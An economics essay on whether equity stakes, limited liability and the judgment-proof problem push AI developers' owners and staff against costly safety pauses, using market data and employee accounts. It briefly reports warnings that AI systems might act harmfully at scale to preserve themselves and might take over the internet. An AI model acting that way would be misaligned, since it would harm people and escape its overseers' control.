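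After a hurricane, moderately distressed companies moved toward riskier lines of business by closing some operations and expanding others with poor growth prospects. This made them more likely to fail over the next ten years. It resembles Jensen and Meckling's gamble, in which shareholders accept a worse project because it is riskier. The most distressed companies had even more reason to gamble, but if anything they became safer. Many had broken the terms of their loans, which gave their creditors more control.

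An earlier draft by the same three economists, *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?* (Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee, 2012), supports the same conclusion. They measured a company's actual trouble by how soon it went bankrupt, and its apparent trouble by a standard score based on its accounts. Only companies that managed to hide their condition shifted toward risk. Later bankruptcy is an imperfect measure, since a risky investment can itself cause the bankruptcy that marks a company as having been in trouble.

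Shareholders' interests can also change with the amount of debt. In Purnanandam (2008), *Financial distress and corporate risk management*, shareholders of a moderately indebted company choose to reduce risk even after the company has borrowed, because financial trouble would be costly for them too. The model predicts that companies will hedge more against risks such as changing prices as their debts grow, up to a point, and that very heavily indebted companies will hedge less.

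### What restrains managers

The theory assumes that the manager acts only in the shareholders' interests and makes a single decision. Real managers usually want to keep their jobs or find new ones, and a gamble that bankrupts the company looks bad on their record even if it was good for the shareholders on average. They may also need to borrow again. Gilje quotes Jensen and Meckling's own view that a manager with a reputation for cheating lenders would pay more for capital later, which increases the benefits of treating lenders fairly, or "sainthood".

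The drilling results suggest that lenders strongly influence how much risk a company takes. Companies cut risk most if they borrowed from banks or had to repay soon, and if their loan agreements contained more and stricter financial covenants. None of the bank agreements limited exploration directly, but a bank could still influence drilling because a company that broke a covenant on, say, its profits or total debt would need the bank's cooperation to carry on.

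Most of these restraints depend on managers facing consequences later. A manager who causes a bankruptcy has to explain it to the next employer, but after extinction there would be no next employer. Reputation can still influence an AI developer's managers beforehand, since staff, customers and regulators may react badly to a company that looks reckless. This influence is weaker if the danger is hard to see from outside, much as it was for the companies that hid their financial trouble.

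Creditors could step in because they had a contract, regular information about the company and the power to demand their money. Few people outside an AI developer have anything comparable. At Anthropic, the trust that can elect a majority of the board probably comes closest, since it has power over the company and no claim on its profits. But the trust would have to act without the financial incentive of a bank, which restrains a borrower to protect its own money.

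## Account for disasters that leave survivors to claim damages

Limited liability is a law that keeps shareholders from losing more than they invested. A legislature could repeal it and make them pay the damages that their company can't. Extinction would also limit their financial losses, and no law could change that, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay. But an AI developer could also cause a disaster that most people survive, for instance if criminals used its model to spread a virus or shut down power grids. The victims could then claim damages, and the law would determine how much the shareholders lost.

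Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has to pay for all the harm it causes.

| Harm | Owners' loss with limited liability | Owners' loss with unlimited liability |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Extinction | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The last column assumes that the owners have enough other wealth to pay. Limited liability matters only in the $20 trillion disaster, which costs more than the company is worth but leaves survivors to claim damages.

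The boundary between the two limits isn't sharp. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. But even at $1 million per life, the damages would come to $830 trillion, or roughly seven years of the world's economic output, and nobody could pay most of that under any rule.

Survivable disasters also affect the break-even test, because it counts every outcome that leaves the shares worthless as zero. The chance of survival in the formula should be the chance that people survive and the company stays solvent. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a further 5% chance of a disaster that people survive but the company doesn't. If a pause halves both, the chance that the shares pay something rises from 85% to 92.5%. The break-even loss is then 8.1%, compared with 5.3% when extinction is the only danger. A shareholder who also expects smaller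 catastrophes has somewhat more reason to accept a pause.

### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court might order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so the law gives them no financial reason to avoid causing the other $70,000.

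An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only the $100 million. For the same reason, it might spend too little on running the plant safely.

Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

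x + p(x)H.

An injurer whose assets y are smaller than H, and who looks only at the average result, minimizes

x + p(x)y

instead. If y is a tenth of H, a measure has to prevent at least $10 of expected harm for every dollar it costs before the injurer will pay for it.

The severity of the judgment-proof problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes the required care escapes liability. Under strict liability, the same care only makes an accident less likely, and the company still has to pay if one happens.

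### A developer worth $1.5 trillion

Suppose the developer in the table faces a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, and a precaution costing $50 billion would remove the danger. The precaution would prevent an expected $200 billion of harm, four times its cost. But the owners can lose only the $1.5 trillion the company is worth, so the precaution is worth at most 1% of that to them, or $15 billion. Paying for it would leave them at least $35 billion worse off.

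The owners bear 7.5% of the damage, so they have a financial reason to refuse any precaution that costs more than 7.5% of the harm it prevents. The company would have to be worth $5 trillion before this precaution saved the owners as much as it cost them. An employee with $44 million of the shares would bear about $1.5 million of the cost and avoid an expected loss of $440,000.

The $15 billion is a maximum because courts might not hold the developer responsible, especially if someone else misused its model. Not all of it comes from the threat of lawsuits, because a developer that had caused $20 trillion of damage would probably lose its customers and its permission to operate whatever the courts decided. If its shares would be worthless anyway, liability adds nothing to the owners' incentive.

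Under a negligence rule, the owners still wouldn't pay for the $50 billion precaution, since it would save them only $15 billion. But they might pay for a cheaper one. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would halve the risk, preventing an expected $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, it would save the owners $7.5 billion, so they would refuse. Under a negligence rule that requires only this precaution, paying for it would remove all their liability and save them $15 billion, so they would agree.

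But a court would have to decide what counts as adequate care for a technology that its own developers don't fully understand. It would probably look at what the company knew. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

Owners with broad portfolios have another reason to want the precaution. Suppose half of the $20 trillion in damage fell on other companies that the same investors own. The precaution would then save them a further $100 billion in expected losses, so they should be willing to pay the $50 billion. Founders and employees, who run the company, typically have most of their wealth in it and would still lose money on the precaution.

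### Who would insure it

In principle, insurance could make the developer pay for the whole risk through its premiums. Shavell explains why companies with too few assets to cover the harm they could cause may not buy it. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium pays for harm that they would never have had to pay for. In Shavell's model, people who don't mind risk never buy such a policy, and people who dislike risk buy one only if their assets are above a certain level.

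Insuring the developer's full $20 trillion risk at a fair premium would cost $200 billion and spare its owners an expected loss of $15 billion. If the 1% chance is for a single year, the premium is almost three times Anthropic's annualized revenue.

A developer that wanted full insurance might not find it. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A disaster could therefore wipe out shareholders' investment and leave everyone else with the damage that remains after the company has paid out everything it has. Chakravorti complains that the prospectus discusses only the loss to shareholders. In the example, $18.5 trillion of the $20 trillion in damage would remain unpaid.

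### Bankers with less to lose

People seem to take more risks when the law lets them lose less. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880, when states were changing their laws on married people's property. Before the changes, a husband gained control of much of his wife's property, and his creditors could claim it. The new laws protected her property from his creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in similar jobs could therefore stand to lose quite different amounts, depending on when they married.

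Banks whose managers married after a law reduced their liability had more debt relative to their capital and were slower to recognize losses. They also made more risky and fraudulent loans, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Bankers who married later may have differed in other ways, such as being younger. But the effects were strongest among those whose liability had fallen the most, and a difference in age wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

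These bankers ran their banks, so the finding applies more to a chief executive than to someone with a few shares. For ordinary shareholders, the closest precedent is double liability, which was once common at American banks. If a bank failed, its shareholders lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' face value, so someone whose shares had a face value of $1,000 could owe up to another $1,000.

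*Extended Liability at Early American Banks* reports that ownership was more concentrated under double liability, with a few people holding more of the shares. Banks in New York and Pennsylvania also changed how much they borrowed relative to their capital when the states moved from limited to double liability. The concentration may have made banks safer, because a large owner has more reason to watch the managers, but it may also mean that small savers stayed away. Neither the concentration nor the change in borrowing proves that the banks took fewer risks.

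### Parent companies and pollution

A US Supreme Court decision provides a cleaner test. Superfund, the federal law on toxic sites, makes polluters pay for cleanup. The average cleanup costs $43 million, but the Environmental Protection Agency has made much larger claims, including $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion against the mining company Asarco. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

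When the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the government can try to collect from its parent company. Some federal appeals courts used to allow this if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the polluting site. The ruling protected parents where courts had been strict but changed little where they had been lenient.

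Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two kinds of region, looking at plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Over the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the court's hearing, which suggests that investors welcomed the extra protection.

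The plants cut back on prevention, making 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no change in cheaper measures like better record keeping, and no measurable change in output or employment. Under Shavell's theory, companies might both take less care and expand the dangerous activity, but these companies only took less care.

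The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as the theory predicts. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay gained most from swings in the share price. Stock options become more valuable when share prices swing more, so this part of the result is relevant to AI companies that pay their staff in options. The subsidiaries' credit scores got worse. More of them may also have gone out of business, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

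This is probably the best evidence on the question, because the plants didn't choose which region's courts would lose a rule. But it concerns parent companies, and the effect on pollution was modest, so most of the care that plants were taking must have had other causes, such as regulation or concern for their reputation.

### Moving dangerous work to small companies

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the government fined the firm $3.8 million, which it never paid because it was worth $32 by then.

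Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this was a wider pattern. Many workplace hazards, such as chemicals that cause cancer, make people ill only decades later. A large company can leave the hazardous step to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the workers sue. They tested this with data on new small firms in the US between 1967 and 1980, when courts were making it easier to win damages, and found that more had appeared in hazardous industries than general trends would suggest.

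Nobody observed the founders' motives, though. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, rely on the study but note that it doesn't separate subsidiaries of larger companies from independent firms. They also cite more direct evidence from two companies. Philip Morris created a holding company partly to protect its businesses from one another's liabilities, and Shell announced plans to use contractors to ship crude oil after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

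*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) showed that small firms could multiply even if every company could pay its damages in full. If heavier liability raises costs more for a big plant than for a small one, existing companies shrink, and new ones may enter to serve the customers those companies give up. The number of new firms alone is therefore not proof that anyone was avoiding lawsuits.

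Alberini and Austin compared the severity of dangerous chemical spills across US states and years. Between 1987 and 1995, the number of states with strict liability for toxic sites rose from 27 to 40. Strict liability appeared to reduce the damage from spills only after Alberini and Austin allowed for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt it.

The result also depends on the chemical. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, by Alberini and Austin, finds that the liability rule doesn't help explain the number of halogenated solvent spills. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms seem to cause a disproportionate number of the spills under strict liability. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* partly supports Ringleb and Wiggins's account. It concludes that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but that the number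 of small firms hasn't necessarily grown.

Small firms aren't always less careful than large ones. Alberini and Austin cite Beard (1990), which found that care doesn't necessarily increase with a company's assets when the size of the damage is uncertain. One reason is that if a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to its victims, so safety costs its owners less than it seems to.

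An AI developer couldn't easily copy Allied Chemical, since a firm worth $32 can't train a leading model. The developer could leave the riskiest uses of its models to small customers with little to lose, but the example suggests it might not need to, because even a company worth $1.5 trillion can be judgment-proof if the disaster is large enough.

### What limited liability is good for

The standard defense of limited liability comes from Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. Modern companies depend on investors who know little about the business and leave it to professional managers. These investors can be passive because each risks only a small sum. If they could lose their homes, they would have to watch the managers closely, at great expense, or not invest.

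Shareholders would also have to watch each other's wealth. If creditors can collect the whole debt from any shareholder, the richest will end up paying for the rest, so each holder wants the others to be rich too. A share would be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to a poor one, so there could be no single market price. Takeovers would be harder because the buyer is usually richer than the sellers. Easterbrook and Fischel consider this a serious loss because the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to run a company well.

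Diversification normally makes investing safer, but without limited liability it could make it more dangerous. Suppose a woman has $100,000 spread evenly over 100 companies. With limited liability, she loses $1,000 if one of them causes a disaster it can't pay for. If she had to pay her share of damages like those in the $20 trillion example, she would lose about $13,300. If each company had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing such a disaster, she would have almost a 10% chance of facing at least one such bill. She might do better to own shares in two or three companies that she understood well, but then an ordinary business failure would cost her much more.

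Managers would respond to their investors' fears by turning down risky projects, including ones worth doing on average, such as developing new medicines. Companies would also find it harder to raise money for these projects. In the example, unlimited liability would add an expected $185 billion to the owners' losses, about 12% of the company's value. Buyers who dislike risk would want a discount much larger than 12%, and many would presumably refuse to buy at any price.

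Hansmann and Kraakman think most of this can be avoided. They propose making each shareholder liable only in proportion to their holding, so that someone with 1% of the shares owes 1% of the unpaid damages. The wealth of the other shareholders then matters much less, and a share can again have close to a single price. They would keep limited liability toward lenders and suppliers, who, unlike accident victims, chose to deal with the company.

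Easterbrook and Fischel accept that such victims bear some risk without being paid for it, but they expect that risk to be small because companies have reasons to insure. That is plausible for a delivery van crash, but much less so for a disaster that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover.

The size of the harm is in dispute. Hansmann and Kraakman say that the available evidence can't settle whether limited liability is worth keeping for accidents, and that its defenders should have to prove their case. LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* cites an estimate that the risk limited liability shifts onto others costs the economy 20% of GDP. That seems high, since toxic ground pollution rose by only 5% to 9% when the Supreme Court strengthened parent companies' protection from liability. However, pollution is just one of the harms involved.

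### How much unlimited liability could collect

If the developer caused $20 trillion of damage, it would first pay out its $1.5 trillion, leaving $18.5 trillion unpaid. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, shareholders would owe another $12.33 for every dollar of shares they held.

| Owner's shares | Bill for unpaid damages |
|---|---|
| $1,000 (a small saver) | $12,300 |
| $44 million (an employee) | $543 million |
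| $20 billion (a cofounder) | $247 billion |

The saver could probably pay, perhaps by taking out a loan. The employee and the cofounder could not, because most of their wealth was in the shares that had just become worthless. They would go bankrupt, and their other assets would go to the victims. *Large‐Scale Risks and Technological Change* notes that shareholders' assets won't always cover a catastrophe even without limited liability. Here the rule would collect most reliably from people like the saver, who had no say in what the company did.

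LoPucki would instead make the people who control a company liable for the harm it does, whether or not they own shares. Victims could usually bring one lawsuit instead of thousands. Whoever was in control at the time of the wrongful act would be liable, so a chief executive couldn't escape by selling their shares and resigning before the disaster. But no chief executive could pay $18.5 trillion, and one who would be bankrupted by a $100 billion disaster would lose no more money in one 200 times larger.

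Unlimited liability would only slightly change an employee's calculation about a pause. Take the earlier case with a 10% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of a survivable disaster, both of which a pause would halve. Suppose the employee has $10 million in shares and $5 million in other savings, and the courts would take all of it after the survivable disaster. The pause would then protect an expected $125,000 of the savings, which would raise the break-even loss from 8.1% to about 9.5%. A pause that took 30% off the shares would still cost the employee far more than it saved.

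## Check the prediction against AI investors and employees

People don't always act on their incentives, so the argument needs checking against how investors and employees behave. Investors are easier to check because their trades set public prices, while employees' reasons for backing or opposing a pause are mostly private.

### How share prices should respond

Suppose an AI company's shares would be worth $100 if people were certain to survive, and a report raises investors' estimate of the chance of extinction from 5% to 15%. The shares should move little, or at most fall in line with other investments that pay off in the same years, because cash and government bonds offer no protection from extinction. If extinction were like bankruptcy, which leaves cash and bonds with their value, the shares would fall from about $95 to $85.

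A credible slowdown is different because it lowers what the shares pay if humanity survives, while cash keeps its value. The one-year delay in the earlier table cut the shares' value by about 9%.

In September 2026, investors received both kinds of news within a week.

### Coxon's warning

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios reported that the post soon had more than 115 million views. Coxon was the colleague Hubinger publicly supported.

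Investors were mostly unworried, according to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and said the question doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue these companies could earn. Axios added that the warnings might help AI companies, since governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

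The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that opinions varied widely. Some investors feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was far less worried about the end of humanity than about security or operational failures. His example was CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. These are all fears of losing money in a future where investors are still alive.

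The comments fit the prediction, but they come from four people, and Axios didn't report what share prices did that week. Investors might also ignore extinction because they think the warnings are nonsense. Axios's own conclusion, "Existential risk is hard to hedge," came closer to the argument about shares.

### The fall in AI shares on September 14

Markets reopened on Monday, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace and his rivals publicly agreed. Most of the closing figures below come from the Associated Press story *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Those for AMD, Micron and Sandisk come from *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026).

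| | Change on September 14 | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | major investor in OpenAI |
| Micron, Sandisk | about −5% | make memory and storage chips |
| AMD | −4% | makes AI chips |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | makes AI chips |
| SpaceX | −2% | develops AI as part of its business |
| S&P 500 index | −0.5% | covers 500 large US companies |
| Adobe | +5.3% | sells software that AI may replace |
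| Intuit | +5.5% | sells software that AI may replace |
| Autodesk | +7.8% | sells software that AI may replace |

Shares in suppliers elsewhere fell too. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make memory chips in South Korea, lost more than 6% and 4%, and the European chip companies ASML and Infineon were down more than 5% and 7% in early trading, according to *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026).

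Some of the biggest buyers of AI chips gained that morning. Alphabet, which owns Google, rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centers and collect the returns on the ones they had. By the close, the technology sector of the S&P 500 had lost 1.67% and communication services, which includes Alphabet and Meta, had gained 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

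This split matters because Amodei had combined his call for a slowdown with a new warning that, within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. If the warning had frightened investors into selling, it's hard to see why they would have bought Adobe, whose shareholders would die along with Nvidia's. The prospect of a slowdown explains the split much better, because chipmakers would lose orders and software companies would have more time before AI competed with them.

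### How much one Monday can show

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had gone public by then, so nobody could see how much their own shareholders expected to lose from the slowdown. Falling share prices at their suppliers are a poor substitute, because a joint pause could even raise developers' profits by letting them spend less on chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales.

SoftBank is a closer substitute because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. But Altman also said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, which would delay a large payment to early investors like SoftBank. SoftBank's 10.7% fall therefore reflects both pieces of news. SpaceX, which develops AI models itself, fell only 2%, though much of its value comes from other businesses.

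Investors had other worries that day. Oil came close to $110 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. Choe notes that AI shares had already been under pressure because investors thought their prices had risen too far. A 3.4% move in Nvidia's share price isn't rare, even on a day with much less news.

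Investors may also have doubted that the slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no company had announced a moratorium on training, and said, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." The same day, President Trump dismissed the need for new controls. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, other developers would use the time to catch up, and China wouldn't slow down at all.

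A small fall in the share price can therefore mean that investors expect a slowdown to reduce the company's value only slightly, or that they think one is unlikely, and the price alone doesn't show which. Suppose a real slowdown would take 30% off Nvidia's value. A fall of 3.4% would then mean that investors had raised the probability of a slowdown by about 11 percentage points. If a slowdown would take 60% off, the same fall would mean they had raised it by less than 6 points.

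Investors have since had one chance to react to a slowdown at a listed developer. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay. The prediction implied a fall, but one too small to detect. Share prices therefore support the prediction only slightly, mostly because of the split between chipmakers and software companies.

### Extinction risk and interest rates

Fear of extinction should raise interest rates. If investors took the risk seriously, they would have less reason to save for later years, and the price of everything that pays off in those years would fall. Suppose a government bond will pay $100 in ten years. At an interest rate of 4%, it costs $67.56 today. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction before it pays, they should offer 10% less, or $60.80. A buyer at that price earns 5.1% a year if people survive.

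The same fear would take 10% off a share that pays out on the same date, say from $80 to $72. More generally, let e be the chance of extinction before the payment date, and let A and B be what the two investments would be worth if survival were certain. The ratio of their prices is

(1 − e)A / (1 − e)B = A/B.

Extinction risk cancels out when we compare the price of a share with that of a bond that pays on the same date, so we can't use the comparison to infer how likely investors think extinction is. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) derive a more general form of this result in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* and look at interest rates instead.

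The researchers chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how US government bond yields changed over the weeks before and after each release. They then repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years to see how often chance would produce changes as large.

Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out luck. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

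The direction is surprising because rapid economic growth should also raise interest rates. People who expect to be rich have less need to save. In a simple model, the average release either lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. It would be strange if better AI made investors less afraid of it, and Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI might enrich wealthy people, who save a lot of what they earn, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

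They also found that the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date changed. The risk of extinction cancels out of that ratio, so something else must have changed as well. A growing fear of extinction may have pushed yields up while a stronger effect pushed them down, but the study doesn't provide evidence of this. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares moved around the releases much as they did around random dates.

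Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell after releases of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers, but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Perhaps open models frighten investors more because nobody can take them back. But investors might equally expect free models to speed up growth, and since either belief could raise yields, interest rates can't be used to tell them apart.

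These studies measure changes around a release, not how much risk investors see overall. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tried to infer the overall level from long-term interest rates. If investors expected AI to cause explosive growth or extinction soon, those rates should have been high after inflation, but they were low. They concluded that such AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong about it.

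Rates have risen a lot since. The ten-year yield climbed from 3.97% to about 5% between February and September 2026 alone, but Choe attributes the rise to inflation, government debt and the war with Iran. An extra tenth of a percentage point due to extinction risk would be hard to detect.

Alarming news about AI might also make AI companies' shares more attractive. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear that AI will take their jobs and income. They buy AI shares as a kind of insurance, because the shares would pay well if it did. A risk of extinction makes this insurance less valuable, because investors wouldn't be alive to collect, but the effect is small if a sudden leap in AI is unlikely. The model isn't tested against data, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen lists several errors in it, though none overturns this result.

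### What Anthropic told buyers of its shares

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November could have read about the danger in its prospectus beforehand. About 90 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company were concerned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It called its own safeguards "incomplete" and said people had already got around some of them. It also warned that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without being told to, perhaps to preserve themselves.

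The offering still raised more money than any before it, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. As the argument predicts, buyers didn't treat a warning of extinction the way they would treat a warning of imminent bankruptcy.

But it's also what you would expect from buyers who didn't believe the warning, or never read it. Companies list every risk they can think of, so investors are used to skimming these pages. The danger also wasn't news by then, since Amodei had given his 25% estimate more than a year earlier. And the amount raised depends on how many shares a company decides to sell, so a record sum doesn't measure how much of the demand came from people who had weighed the risk.

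### Why Carlsmith accepted equity

If the argument is right, equity should give employees a reason to oppose a costly pause, though other motives may outweigh it. The best evidence would come from comparing the decisions of similar employees who hold different amounts of equity. The available evidence consists of a few people's accounts of their own motives and some public acts by people who may not be typical.

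Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. Someone who put the risk at 10% and cared only about their shares would oppose dropping out if it cut the shares' value by more than 10%, which it almost certainly would. Scholl asked him why he was comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe.

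Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for leaders, who have the largest stakes and the most influence. He also agreed that refusing the equity would remove much of the conflict, but noted that a salary creates some of the same pressure because people who cause trouble may lose their jobs.

He planned to accept the equity anyway, at least at first. He could give much of the money away, and he also valued what the money would do for him and his family, including the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects. He wasn't sure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff had to give up equity, for example, some good researchers might choose better-paid work on making models more capable. He said he would try to keep his spending low enough to be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value, and that he might give up the equity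 later.

His account shows that someone can see the conflict clearly and still accept it. But he wrote it before starting the job, so we can't tell from it how the equity will affect him. Deciding to sell later would also be harder if the shares had risen tenfold.

### An employee who hardly thinks about the money

Another Anthropic employee with equity said in the same discussion that their equity had very little effect on their decisions. They couldn't recall even thinking about it when they argued inside the company for something that would cost Anthropic money. They added that if they cared that much about their own wealth, they would put far more effort into reducing their taxes.

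This employee planned to give most of the money away. They said their colleagues would give far more to similar causes, so the employee would want Anthropic to succeed for those causes' sake even without owning shares. If that's right, a donor who refuses equity removes very little of their own incentive. The argument would apply less to someone who wanted the money for themselves.

The employee thought social pressure distorted their judgment much more than equity did. They mentioned their friends and colleagues, the status of a secure job, and the pleasure of knowing things outsiders don't. They guessed that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco influenced how people think about these questions at least ten times as much as equity did.

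Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is weak evidence that it has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to be skeptical. Someone whose shares did affect their judgment could honestly write what the employee wrote, particularly since it's hard to tell whether any one decision makes extinction more likely. They can usually find a respectable reason for the profitable choice.

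The comparison with social pressure is plausible, but equity and social pressure are hard to separate. If nearly everyone a person works with has millions of dollars in the company, the shares may influence what the whole group finds reasonable to say. An employee who gave up all their equity could still feel that pressure. Strong social pressure is therefore not evidence that equity is harmless.

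### Leaving before the shares vest

Coxon's resignation looks like the clearest counterexample. He left Anthropic after four months, and staff must stay for six before any equity vests. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He would have received some shares after two more months and more if he had stayed longer, but that wasn't enough to keep him.

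This doesn't contradict the argument, since other motives can outweigh an incentive. The value of what he gave up isn't public, but a new employee's grant was probably worth far less than the $44 million average. He also didn't hold any shares yet, and it may be easier to give up promised shares than money already in an account.

Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. People seem to leave either very early or after collecting much of their stock, roughly as one would expect if unvested equity kept people in their jobs. But a handful of resignations can't establish that, and the news doesn't cover people who leave quietly or who stay and say nothing.

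Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. An industry-wide slowdown might lower its value, while a slowdown at Anthropic alone would probably raise it. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners. His OpenAI shares are a reason to be slightly careful with what he says about Anthropic, but they don't explain a warning about both companies.

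### The staff letter

At least 1,300 employees eventually backed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. Many of them presumably owned equity, so owning shares doesn't stop people from publicly supporting a slowdown.

The letter is a weak test of the argument, though, because its signers asked for industry-wide tools, and shareholders might gain from a joint slowdown. Signing also had almost no financial effect, since in the earlier example it changed the expected value of a $44 million stake by less than $100 either way. A letter asking Anthropic alone to stop for a year would have been a much stronger test.

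The signers were also self-selected. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by the time it listed, so even if every signer had worked there, three quarters of the staff would not have signed. Some non-signers may have disagreed with the letter or feared for their careers, and others may never have seen it. Nobody has published a comparison of signers' and non-signers' stakes.

Anthropic's equity grants would allow a better test. Engineers with similar jobs who joined a few months apart can have very different amounts at stake because the share price changed between their hiring dates, much as the New England bankers' liability depended on when they married. A researcher could ask these engineers anonymously whether they would support a pause that cut the share price by 30%, and whether they would support one that cost shareholders nothing. If equity affects their judgment, those with more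 at stake should be less willing to support the costly pause but about equally willing to support the free one.

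## Choose a remedy that takes effect before a disaster

Extinction leaves nobody to sue, fine or dismiss, so a penalty that would start afterwards can't deter anyone. To change a shareholder's financial incentive, a remedy has to change what the shareholder gains or loses while people are still alive. The company can pay before it goes ahead, or later if people survive.

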